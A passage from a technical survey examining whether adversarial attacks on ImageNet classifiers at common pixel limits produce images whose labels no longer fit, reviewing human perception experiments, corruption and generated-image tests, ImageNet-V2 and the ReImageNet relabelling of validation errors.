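Training for the larger limit also reduced the clean accuracy of their own method from 72.7% to 51.2%. Scores at the larger limit were so low that they barely separated the methods. On 1,000 images, a score near 7% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so most of the differences in the right-hand column could be due to chance. Low scores alone do not show that the images are invalid, since a fair test can be very hard.

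Yang and colleagues used an even smaller limit for Restricted ImageNet, 0.005, or about 1.3/255. In 2022, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal described 4/255 as the most common setup for ImageNet models. Qin and colleagues based their argument against 16/255 on visible changes in example images, and did not measure how large a limit must be before an attack starts to change what people see.

### What pixel distances predict about visible change

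If an attack brightens one area by the full limit and darkens the area next to it by the same amount, the contrast between them changes by twice the limit. That is about 6% of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 3% on ImageNet at 4/255 and 13% on ImageNet at 16/255. Based on contrast alone, the standard ImageNet attack at 4/255 should produce fewer invalid images than the CIFAR-10 attack, and the older ImageNet limit of 16/255 should produce more.

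Other features of ImageNet could weaken or reverse this prediction. A faint pattern may be easier to notice when it covers hundreds of pixels. ImageNet's narrow classes may also require less change, since a different coat pattern could turn one dog breed into another, while turning a horse into a dog takes a new outline. Pixel distances cannot measure either effect, because L2 and L-infinity assign the same size to a change that draws a dog's face and to the same brightness changes scattered at random.

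## What people see in attacked ImageNet images

Researchers have shown attacked photographs to people because pixel distances cannot show whether a photograph still looks like its label. Some participants named the animal in the picture, and others judged whether a given label was relevant. In several experiments, participants only compared pictures or said whether an attack had altered one, so those results don't show whether the label still fits.

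### Attacks that change the category people report

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested the common assumption that small pixel changes cannot alter the category a person sees. It used Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine animal categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Participants therefore didn't need to know the names of dog breeds or beetles.

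The team computed the changes by running projected gradient descent on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They compared a standard version with three robust ones, trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used untargeted attacks and targeted ones, which pushed the network towards one of the other eight categories. The attack budgets ranged from 0.1 to 50 in L2 length.

The team recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200. The participant then chose one of nine category buttons, with no time limit. Of the 130 trials in a session, 100 could show an attacked picture. The other 30 showed warm-up pictures, unaltered photographs and simple shapes.

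The shapes, a blue circle or triangle, measured inattention. Suppose a participant presses a random button on a share γ of trials. With *N* buttons, the observed rate $\hat p$ of choosing a category relates to the true rate *p* as follows:

$$\hat p=p\,(1-\gamma)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/N}{1-\gamma}$$

Gaziv and colleagues estimated γ for each participant from their errors on the shapes, assuming that an attentive person always recognises a circle. The median γ was 0% and the mean was 4.9%, so the correction makes little difference to the results.

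At an L2 budget of 30, attacks on the robust model trained at budget 3 caused about 90% of people's reports to differ from the original category. Attacks on the standard model had very little effect on people, and random noise of the same length had almost none. The supplement to the paper's published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that people mislabelled 11.6% of unaltered photographs and 13.4% of photographs with random noise up to a length of 30, a difference well within the margin of error.

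The 90% figure does not by itself show that people saw a different animal. They had no "unclear" option, so someone who recognised nothing and guessed would miss the original category eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The targeted attacks give better evidence, because at the same budget people chose the attack's target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Many of these images are therefore deceptive and not just ambiguous. When the team instead blended in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same L2 length, people chose that category no more often than they did for unaltered pictures.

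Targeted attacks also worked on other starting pictures. The success rate was 51% for photographs of the same nine categories from other sources, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random static.

Attacks on the robust model trained at budget 3 were the most effective at disrupting people's perception. Attacks on the model trained at budget 1 disrupted it less, and those on the model trained at budget 10 needed a larger change to the image to have the same effect. This suggests that attacks don't become steadily more misleading to people as models become more robust.

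The team varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds, at a budget of 20, to test whether people would recover the original object if they saw the image for longer than 200 milliseconds. Disruption stayed about the same between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time is unlikely to explain it. However, the Livermore raters who labelled the CIFAR-10 images worked at their own pace and had much longer to look.

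### From a budget of 30 to the benchmark's 4/255

These results show that attacks within a pixel budget can change what people see at ImageNet's resolution, but not that this happens on the ImageNet leaderboard. The leaderboard limits attacks to 4/255 per colour value, which allows a maximum L2 change of 6.1, about a fifth of the budget that produced the 90% and 60% figures.

The experiment included budgets of 5 and 7.5, on either side of 6.1. Gaziv and colleagues plot the human results but don't give error rates for these budgets in the text. Another result allows a rough estimate. People typically needed about twice as large a change as a second network of the same type to be disrupted equally. Human error at a budget of 6 should therefore be close to that network's error at 3, the budget it was trained to withstand, which is probably well below 90%.

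The second result is the smallest budget at which people chose the target category of a targeted attack more than 10% of the time. It was 9 for attacks on the model trained at budget 3 and 11 for the model trained at budget 10. If these thresholds are right, fewer than one in ten targeted attacks would succeed at a budget of 6.1. They may be unreliable, though, because the same list gives values of 47 and 196 for two weaker methods, while Gaziv and colleagues describe a search only between 0 and 30. The team has published the participants' answers and the code for its graphs, so others can calculate the exact rates at small budgets.

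Even an exact error rate at an L2 budget of 6.1 would not be an upper bound on the damage from a 4/255 attack. Every change within 4/255 also fits within that L2 budget, so the most misleading change under the L2 budget must be at least as misleading as the worst one under 4/255. But the experiment used changes that misled a network, not the ones that would mislead people most, so Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds. A better model of human vision might find more effective changes within the same budget.

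The measured rate could also overestimate the benchmark's rate, because an L2 budget allows some changes larger than the benchmark's limit of 4/255 per colour value. If an animal fills a quarter of the picture, an attack with an L2 budget of 6.1 can change every colour value on the animal by 8/255 and leave the background unchanged.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried L-infinity limits. They judged from the pictures that both kinds of limit had comparable effects, but found targeted attacks significantly weaker on models trained against L-infinity attacks. Leaderboard models at 4/255 are usually trained this way, so the main results may overstate the effect of attacks on them. The supplement gives example pictures for this comparison but no human error rates.

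The nine broad categories have the opposite effect. Restricted ImageNet merges 118 dog classes into "dog", so the experiment could not detect a change from one breed to another.

The choice of network also matters, and the leading robust models are much larger than a ResNet-50. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured how closely the changes that fool a network match the pixels people use to recognise objects. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them took larger changes, but the changes matched those pixels less closely. With adversarial training, the changes needed were larger and matched more closely. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust models affect people more, although an attack can alter an important part of an object without making it look like something else.

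The human results are more directly relevant to the older limit of 16/255, which allows an L2 length of up to 24.3, close to the budget of 30. Gaziv and colleagues' measurements support Qin and colleagues' objection to 16/255 with data from people who had no part in designing the attack.

### Noticing a change without seeing a different object

People can notice an attack and still recognise the object. In the bird survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, the 330 participants almost always missed the change at 1/255. They noticed it more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Four in five pictures were attacked, so participants could have scored well by calling every picture altered, but their low detection rate at 1/255 shows they did not.

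The photographs came from a separate bird dataset, but the result suggests that the benchmark's attacks are often visible too, although they are usually described as imperceptible. People can notice an attack from a faint texture across a photograph even when the bird still looks like the same species.

How visible a change is also depends on where it falls. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 35 people pairs of pictures for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. They altered 80 ImageNet photographs until a standard network, Inception v3, assigned 99% confidence to a chosen wrong class. One version of the attack changed the whole picture, while the other concentrated the change in already detailed areas.

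Participants called the pictures identical far more often when the attack placed its changes in detailed areas. A pattern that stands out against a clear sky can disappear among leaves, although the same pixel limit applies to both. This may be partly why Qin and colleagues noticed faint shapes on the white background of the bobsled photograph.

People can also still recognize an image's category after a very visible change. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified ImageNet photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. The researchers chose this type of pattern because it was among the most successful at fooling the models they tested. With ten easily distinguished classes and no time limit, people were more than 93% accurate at every difficulty level.

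An attack can also influence people without changing what they would call the object. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment with pairs of attacked pictures. In one example, both pictures came from the same photograph of a vase, but a network classified one as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants had to say which picture was more cat-like, although neither looked like a cat and they often felt they were guessing. They still chose the picture that matched the attack more often than chance.

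That method can detect very small effects because it makes people choose between two nearly identical pictures. Its results are evidence that people and networks are both somewhat sensitive to the same patterns, but not that the label "vase" no longer fits.

Göpfert and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which certain attacks made people's decisions worse when they had little time. Brief viewing gives the brain less time to refine its first impression, and some researchers think this makes human vision more like a simple feedforward network. But a benchmark label should match what people see when they look normally, so a mistake that disappears with a longer look is weak evidence that the image is invalid.

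### Attacks that find a second object

An attack can also make a network give an answer that people consider reasonable, without changing what they see. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked a standard ResNet-101 on validation photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The attack changed each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at most ten steps of 0.001, for a total of no more than 2.6/255, which is below the benchmark's limit. The network's accuracy fell from 77.31% to 7.96%.

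Five people on Mechanical Turk saw each attacked picture with the network's new answer and said whether that class was relevant to the image. Stock and Cisse counted an answer as correct if at least four of the five accepted it. In a related experiment on unaltered photographs, they had checked more than 500 answers themselves and found that this rule almost never accepted a wrong label.

The attack changed the network's correct answers on 69.35% of the test set. The raters accepted the new answers for 22.01% of these images, or 15.26% of the set. Counting these answers as correct reduces the network's error from 92.04% to 76.78%.

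One photograph has the stored label "jeep", but the network classified the attacked version as an "ambulance". Stock and Cisse found that the attack had shifted the network's attention to parts of the picture that supported this answer, such as a red cross. The attack probably did not create the cross, because the changes were very small and came from a standard model. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, attacks from such models had almost no effect on people.

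In cases like this, "jeep" may still be a correct label for an ambiguous or multi-object image. The raters were not asked about the stored label, so their answers cannot separate such cases from images whose stored label had become wrong. A label can also be "relevant" without being the "best description" of an image.

A comparison with the unaltered photographs would show how much the attack contributed. If people accepted "ambulance" just as often for the original jeep picture, the attack would have changed only the network's answer. Stock and Cisse did not make this comparison, but they showed people the ResNet-101's mistakes on unaltered validation images, and about 58% of its answers counted as acceptable under the same rule. That sample covered all 1,000 classes, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people find mistakes on attacked images less reasonable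 than ordinary mistakes.

In another version of the test, people saw only the parts of each attacked picture that seemed to matter most to the network's answer. Acceptance rose from 22.01% for whole pictures to 30.80%. Sometimes the smaller view revealed a real object people had overlooked, such as a tripod. Other times, hiding the surroundings made a wrong answer such as "torch" or "honeycomb" look plausible. The whole-picture figure is therefore the better guide to how people would judge the benchmark's images.

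### Attacks that lead to similar classes

Many other attacks lead to a class that closely resembles the original. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 validation images that seven standard networks all classified correctly. They attacked these images using one network and recorded the wrong answers the others gave, which yielded 289,244 successful attacks.

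In 71% of these cases, the wrong answer was already among the second network's five most likely classes for the unaltered picture. Many attacks also stayed within the same group of animals. If an attack picked one of the other 999 classes at random, this would happen much less often:

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong answers within the group | Expected from a random wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
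| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors plausible misclassifications and question whether they should count as successful attacks, but did not ask people to judge the pictures. A network that confuses two terrier breeds is still wrong if the photograph clearly shows the labeled breed. One of their two attacks allowed changes of up to 38/255, almost ten times the benchmark's limit.

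Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the same pattern holds for robust models at 4/255. They attacked three robust models, targeting randomly chosen classes. The attacks succeeded on at most 0.5% of images at 4/255 and on 38% to 43.8% at 16/255. The smaller limit is rarely enough to make a robust model predict an arbitrary class, although it can still allow many errors when any wrong class counts as a success.

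If so, the successful attacks on the leaderboard should mostly change the prediction to a class that the model already gave a fairly high probability, such as a similar breed or another object in the scene. A dog that turns into a turtle, as in the targeted attacks at a budget of 30, should be rare. Invalid images at 4/255 would also be harder to spot than the CIFAR-10 horse that looks like a dog, because many people couldn't name the breed even in the original photograph.

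### No human test of the leading models at 4/255

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people labelled ImageNet pictures attacked at 4/255 on a leading robust model. The newest human test of robust ImageNet models, by Reznik and colleagues, used pictures from an image generator instead of photographs altered within a pixel limit. The closest experiments each lack part of what a direct test needs:

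| Experiment | Model under attack | Size of the change | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaziv and colleagues | Standard and robust ResNet-50 | L2 length of 0.1 to 50 | Which of nine animal categories the picture shows |
| Stock and Cisse | Standard ResNet-101 | Up to ten steps of 0.001 | Whether the network's answer is relevant |
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* | ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 | 1/255 to 8/255 | Whether an attack altered the picture |
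| Göpfert and colleagues | Standard Inception v3 | Enough for 99% certainty in a wrong class | Whether two pictures are identical |

Published scores limit how much accuracy a model could have lost because the attack made images invalid. The billion-parameter model by Wang and colleagues classifies 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and 71.0% of attacked ones. It therefore fails on about 16 of every 100 images without an attack, and the attack adds about 13 failures. Even if the attack had made all 13 of those images invalid, that would explain no more than 13 points of lost accuracy. For the Livermore model on CIFAR-10, the limit is 20 points.

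The true number for ImageNet is probably much lower than 13. If people accepted 22% of the model's new answers, as they did for Stock and Cisse's standard network, the model would gain about 3 points. This is only an illustration, because a robust model's mistakes may seem more reasonable to people. Some of those 3 points would also come from second objects that were already in the photographs.

A direct test would not need many images. On RobustBench's 5,000 validation photographs, an attack that adds 13 errors per 100 changes about 645 correct answers to wrong ones. If five people judged each picture, they would make 3,225 judgements, which would take about 32 sessions of the length that Gaziv and colleagues used. Including the unaltered versions would double the work, but it would show which faults came from the attack. It would be harder to find people who can reliably apply ImageNet's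 narrow labels, or to give participants enough help to do so.

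## People and models compared on corrupted, re-collected and generated images

Researchers have also asked people to classify images from robustness tests that don't limit how much pixels can change. These include photographs with heavy noise or overlays, new photographs of the same classes, and pictures from an image generator. When people and models fail on the same images, the images may be invalid or ambiguous. The model is more likely to be wrong if people agree on a different answer.

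### Generated images that split robust models

Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images, each designed to get different answers from two robust ImageNet models. They used four models trained at 4/255: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L. The models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%.

For each image, the team picked two models and gave each its own target class from a list of eight, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other. BigGAN, an image generator that had learned from ImageNet photographs, drew the candidate pictures. A search algorithm then adjusted the generator's 130 input numbers to make this quantity as small as possible:

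$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

Here $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the first model assigns to its class *A* for picture *x*, and $f_2(B\mid x)$ is the probability that the second model assigns to *B*. The sum approaches zero only if both probabilities approach one. In each round, the algorithm tried 22 settings and shifted its search towards the best ones. The team ran the search at least eight times for every combination of models and classes, and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

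An earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, which changed pixels directly, led to the choice of a generator. People often couldn't recognise anything in the images on which two robust models disagreed, so there was no human answer to compare with the models' answers.

Sixty people took part online. Each classified 168 of the images, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two models' classes, without knowing where the labels came from, and marked whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit.

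ResNet-101 matched people's answers on 51.3% of the images that targeted it, ConvNeXt-L on 50.8%, Swin-L on 49.3% and ViT-B on 48.6%. These figures average 50% by design, because the two models compared on each image always give opposite answers and the person must pick one of them, so exactly one model matches.

The experiment could still have shown that one model agrees with people much more often than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. In the six head-to-head comparisons using people's actual answers, the model that agreed with people more often matched at most 57.9% of their answers, and no difference was statistically significant.

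### The human noise ceiling

These results would be of little use for judging the models if people had answered at random. Reznik and colleagues therefore estimated a human noise ceiling, a measure of how well other people's answers predict one person's answer. They predicted each participant's answer from the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same image.

Suppose eight people choose "lion" and two choose "garbage truck". Whichever person is left out, most of the other nine choose "lion". Predicting "lion" is therefore right for eight of the ten people, so the image scores 80%. An image that all ten people label the same way scores 100%.

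On the images that targeted each model, this method predicted people's answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, far more often than the model did. Across all 1,008 images, the figure was 85.9%. Including the person's own vote in the majority gives an upper bound of 88.1%. The two bounds differ only on images that split people five to five, which score 0% under the first and 50% under the second. The 2.2-point gap therefore implies that only about 44 images, or 4%, split people evenly.

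The models did no better where the human answer was clearest. They matched people 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on images that all ten people classified the same way. They matched 48.0% to 52.6% of the answers that people marked as certain, while the majority answer of the other people matched at least 92.6%. Disagreement between people therefore can't explain most of the models' errors in this experiment.

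### Robust models that the images did not target

A search that targets a particular model may find weaknesses that no other model shares. Reznik and colleagues therefore tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, none of which had been used to create the images. They counted whichever of the two candidate classes a model scored higher as that model's answer.

These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Pairs of models agreed only 67.2% of the time, so the models did not share a consistent alternative to the human view.

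The 17 models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 38.8% to 61.4%, but the more robust models did not agree with people significantly more often. Neither did larger models or those with higher clean accuracy. The strongest correlation found was −0.31. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could have gone undetected.

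These images differ from any photograph by far more than the 4/255 limit, so adversarial training does not directly teach a model how to classify them. The experiment shows that a model with high robust accuracy can still answer differently from people. It does not measure how many attacked photographs on the leaderboard are invalid.

### What a choice between two labels hides

The noise ceiling measures how consistently people chose between two labels, not whether either label fits the image. Participants had no button for "neither" or "unclear". Someone looking at a brown, furry shape may be sure that "lion" is a better answer than "garbage truck" without recognizing a lion. Ten people could all choose "lion" for such an image but might give several different answers if they could choose from all 1,000 classes.

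The confidence ratings help only partly, because they measure confidence in the choice between the two labels. Reznik and colleagues inspected the shapes informally and found some easy to recognise and others ambiguous or hard to describe.

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with the same family of generators that gave judges more options. They could answer that a picture showed the intended class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful, and they could open a web image search if they didn't know the class.

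The team first used BigGAN to generate an image of a random ImageNet class, and kept it only if the classifier under test labelled it correctly. They then changed values inside the generator, allowing larger and larger changes until the classifier gave a wrong label the team had picked at random. This attack can alter an object's shape, position or colour. In one example, it darkened the sky and added erupting lava to an image of a volcano, which the classifier then labelled "goldfish".

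Five judges decided by majority vote whether to reject each picture. In an average test, they rejected 53 of 192 pictures (28%) before any attack. The rate ranged from 24% to 42% across 16 tests, which paired each of four classifiers with each of four kinds of change and reused many of the same starting pictures.

The classifier had given the intended answer for each of these rejected pictures, so a benchmark without the human check would have counted those answers as correct.

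The 28% does not transfer directly to Reznik and colleagues' images. Dunn and colleagues drew from all of ImageNet's classes, including narrow ones that a generator may draw badly, while Reznik and colleagues used eight easily distinguished classes. But their search pulled each image towards two classes at once, which probably makes unclear objects more common. Repeating the experiment with the four answers that Dunn and colleagues offered would show how many of the images have a valid label.

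Dunn and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judges accepted the picture both before and after it. They looked for the smallest change that fooled each of two robust ResNet-50 models and two standard models. Changes to the generator's first layers affect coarse features such as shape. Average changes of 29 and 33 units to these layers fooled the robust models, compared with 89 and 97 for the standard ones. The robust models were harder to fool through fine features such as texture, which took changes of 102 and 141 units, compared with 7.4 and 24 for the standard models. Adversarial training seems to have made the models depend more on coarse features, which an attack can also exploit.

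### Corruptions that people can see through

Whether people can still recognise the object in a corrupted photograph depends on the type of corruption and its severity.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested six people and five models on images overlaid with a geometric pattern, which was about 50% opaque at the hardest level. The people stayed above 93% accuracy, so the labels still fit these images. Their accuracy fell only gradually as the pattern grew stronger, while that of several models dropped steeply. Even the best model got about 13% of the images wrong at the hardest level.

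The human test used only 25 images per level, so each image counts for four percentage points of accuracy, and the models classified a much larger set. The exact gap between people and models is therefore uncertain. But people's high accuracy implies that few of the images were invalid, at least for ten classes that look nothing like each other.

In a larger study covering many more types of change, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people in a darkened laboratory. The 17 sets of images included sketches, silhouettes, photographs in the style of paintings, and photographs with graded levels of noise or blur. People and 52 models sorted the images into the same 16 broad categories. The team pointed out that most earlier sets of this kind had no human data, so researchers could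 not assume that people would recognise nearly every image.

The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets. But people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, so their error rate doesn't measure how many images are invalid.

### Do people and models fail on the same images?

If unreadable images caused most of the errors, people and models should tend to fail on the same ones. Two accuracy scores can't test this, because a person and a model could each get 80% right and make completely different mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

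$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance, so a high raw overlap is weak evidence that they make errors on the same images. A κ of 1 means that they fail on the same images, and a κ of 0 means that they overlap no more than expected by chance.

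Geirhos and colleagues found that the models' errors differed substantially from people's, while most models made similar errors to one another. This is evidence against the idea that models make errors mainly because the images confuse people too. Models trained on larger datasets often made errors more like people's, so the evidence may be weaker for newer models.

Adversarially trained models did worse on degraded and rotated images than their robust accuracy might suggest. Among five ResNet-50 models with different strengths of adversarial training, the more strongly trained ones made more errors on random degradations. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. Rotation removes no detail, so invalid labels are unlikely to explain that drop. However, the same models relied more on shape than on texture, as people do.

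### Corruptions that defeat people too

Some test sets deliberately include images that people cannot classify. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built one such set, *LAION-C*, with about 131,000 images in 16 broad categories. It uses six artificial distortions, each at five levels. One distortion replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures of a similar colour, and another breaks the photograph into bent vertical lines.

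The researchers set the hardest level of each distortion so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, would perform no better than chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. Images that people classify no better than chance are invalid. If people were at chance on the hardest level of all six distortions, the invalid images from that level would make up a fifth of the set. Their share could be smaller, because for some distortions only the transformer may have fallen to chance.

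Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a laboratory, each of whom classified 600 images and had 2.5 seconds to look at each one. The best models matched or outperformed the best students. A distorted image that people fail to classify may therefore still contain information about its class, because a model may combine faint traces of colour or texture that people cannot use.

This complicates the idea of an invalid image. If a model identifies the class of the original photograph in a picture that no person can identify, the benchmark counts its answer as correct, even though what people see doesn't support the label. Removing such images would lower the score of a model that classifies them correctly, whereas the removals in the Livermore study could only raise the model's score.

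Li and colleagues also checked the photographs by hand before distorting them, and removed any that showed objects from more than one of the 16 categories or required particular cultural knowledge. The originals should therefore rarely show objects from several categories, but two of the distortions add small pictures that may show other objects.

### New photographs of the same classes

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2 and found that models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on its new photographs than on ImageNet's original ones. Either the models had become too closely adapted to the original dataset, or the new photographs were harder or had worse labels.

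*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people also do worse on the new set, ImageNet-V2, than on the original validation set. Five members of the research team trained to use all 1,000 classes. They practised on 3,000 images, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and asked a dog competition judge about difficult breeds. Each person then labelled 1,000 images from each set, mixed together to hide their source. During the test, they could look at the guide and 100 training photographs per class.

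The team scored people and models by multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is any of an image's valid labels. Each cell below gives the accuracy on ImageNet, followed by the accuracy on ImageNet-V2:

| | All images | Object classes only | Images that people labelled quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2%, 75.7% | 82.5%, 72.8% | 86.8%, 79.6% |
| Best model | 95.5%, 89.6% | 95.0%, 89.1% | 96.2%, 92.3% |
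| Lowest of five people | 91.9%, 91.1% | 97.0%, 96.7% | 97.6%, 97.5% |
| Highest of five people | 97.3%, 96.7% | 99.1%, 99.8% | 99.5%, 99.7% |

All 72 models lost between 5 and 8 points of accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, while each person's accuracy changed by less than one point. The new photographs were no harder for people, so human confusion cannot explain the models' remaining drop.

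A second check uses only the images that people labelled in a median time of a minute or less, which are likely to be the clearest photographs. The best model's accuracy fell by 3.9 points on these images, compared with 5.9 points on all images, so about two thirds of the drop remains when the harder photographs are removed.

The participants also decided which labels were valid. Three of them had seen the test images during an earlier labelling phase, but then took a six-month break from the data. The other two had not seen the images and still scored higher than the best model on ImageNet-V2. When the team reviewed the answers, they hid each person's own labels and mixed in predictions from models. These precautions make it unlikely that bias produced the whole difference.

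Missing labels explain part of the original drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 models, which lost roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. The gap narrowed noticeably when any valid label counted as correct, and the paper attributes the drop largely to single-label scoring. Shankar and colleagues' results suggest that labels play a smaller role, since the models they tested still lost 5 to 8 points after the correction. The two studies used different models and label sets, which could explain some of the disagreement.

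### Why human mistakes on ImageNet are hard to interpret

All five participants in Shankar and colleagues' study misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of them from object classes. The two sets shared only two images, both of dogs. If the images themselves had caused most of these failures, the sets should have overlapped much more.

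An older comparison found more overlap. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), one trained annotator labelled 1,500 images and got about 76 (5.1%) wrong. The score allowed five guesses per image. GoogLeNet, the winning model that year, failed on 30 of those 76 images and on about 72 others. Unrelated errors would have coincided on only about five images, so the error consistency is about 0.3. Images that the annotator also got wrong could therefore account for at most about 30% of the model's errors. Some of those 30 images may have been mislabelled, and others may have shown a species that neither could identify.

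A second annotator in the same study had an error rate of 12.0%, more than twice the first annotator's. The study concluded that people need substantial training to compete on this task. An untrained person's mistake on an ImageNet image is therefore weak evidence that the image is invalid.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) re-scored the answers of the best of the five trained participants with updated labels and found an accuracy of 97.4% (99.0% on objects and 95.4% on animals and other organisms). Two newer models scored higher overall, although the person was still slightly better on objects. Object classes would give the clearest results in an ImageNet version of the Livermore study, because a trained person who cannot name the object in an attacked photograph would almost certainly have recognised it before the attack.

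## How many ImageNet labels are wrong or incomplete before any attack

About 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set do not fit their photographs, and another 31% fit but leave out at least one other ImageNet class that people see in them. These figures come from ReImageNet, the most thorough relabelling so far. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues annotated all 50,000 validation images from scratch and reported the results in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026).

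### How ImageNet got its labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the faults to how ImageNet's creators collected the images. They took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For each class, they queried several search engines with its name and synonyms, and also added the broader term above it in the hierarchy, so a search for the dog breed "whippet" also included "whippet dog". They labeled every image they found with the class they had searched for.

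Mechanical Turk workers then checked the results. They saw a description of one class above a grid of images and selected every image that contained an object of that class, ignoring clutter as instructed. An image stayed in the dataset if a convincing majority selected it.

No one chose between classes when labeling ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff et al., 2020) shows a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Both labels look plausible to someone who does not know that ImageNet also has classes for feather boas and school buses. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and if a search returned the wrong breed, most workers would not have noticed. Workers were also told to ignore clutter, so they accepted many photographs of several objects.

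### How ReImageNet works

To relabel a photograph, an annotator must decide which of the 1,000 classes it shows. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so Volkov and colleagues sorted them into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group. They recruited and trained seven annotators, who worked through one group at a time. Before labelling, the annotators looked through the images of each class and wrote a working definition of it.

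For each photograph, the annotators drew a box around every object of an ImageNet class that stood out on first viewing. An object detector suggested up to five boxes, which the annotators could accept, change or ignore. The screen also listed a second model's 20 most likely classes, with example pictures. Annotators could mark an object as "not sure" or record that the image contained no ImageNet class.

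| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, which is the stored label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the stored label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, which is not the stored label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the stored label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 wrong labels, or 12.1%. The two rows with several classes add up to 33.3%, and about half of those images have exactly two classes. In 912 of those images, the annotators' labels all belong to a single object with several correct names, such as a woollen cardigan, which counts as both "cardigan" and "wool". That leaves about 31.5% of all images with separate objects of different classes.

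The error rate also depends on how the classes are defined. When a class name did not match its photographs, the team usually changed the definition and kept the images. For instance, WordNet's class "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to spikes of grain, but most of its photographs show corn. Relabelling the images by WordNet's original definitions would reveal more wrong labels.

ReImageNet has errors of its own. The annotators all have a European background and are not wildlife experts. The team had to trace one photograph to a biologist in Utah to establish that the snake in it, whose stored label was "Saharan horned viper", was a sidewinder. The models' suggestions may also have influenced the annotators. A mistake in a shared class definition affects every image of that class.

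*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the labels, which covered 625 classes. Annotators looked again at images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, and in about half of these cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own. The team has since begun a second check of the whole set with suggestions from stronger models, and expects only minor changes.

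### Why earlier relabellings found fewer multi-object images

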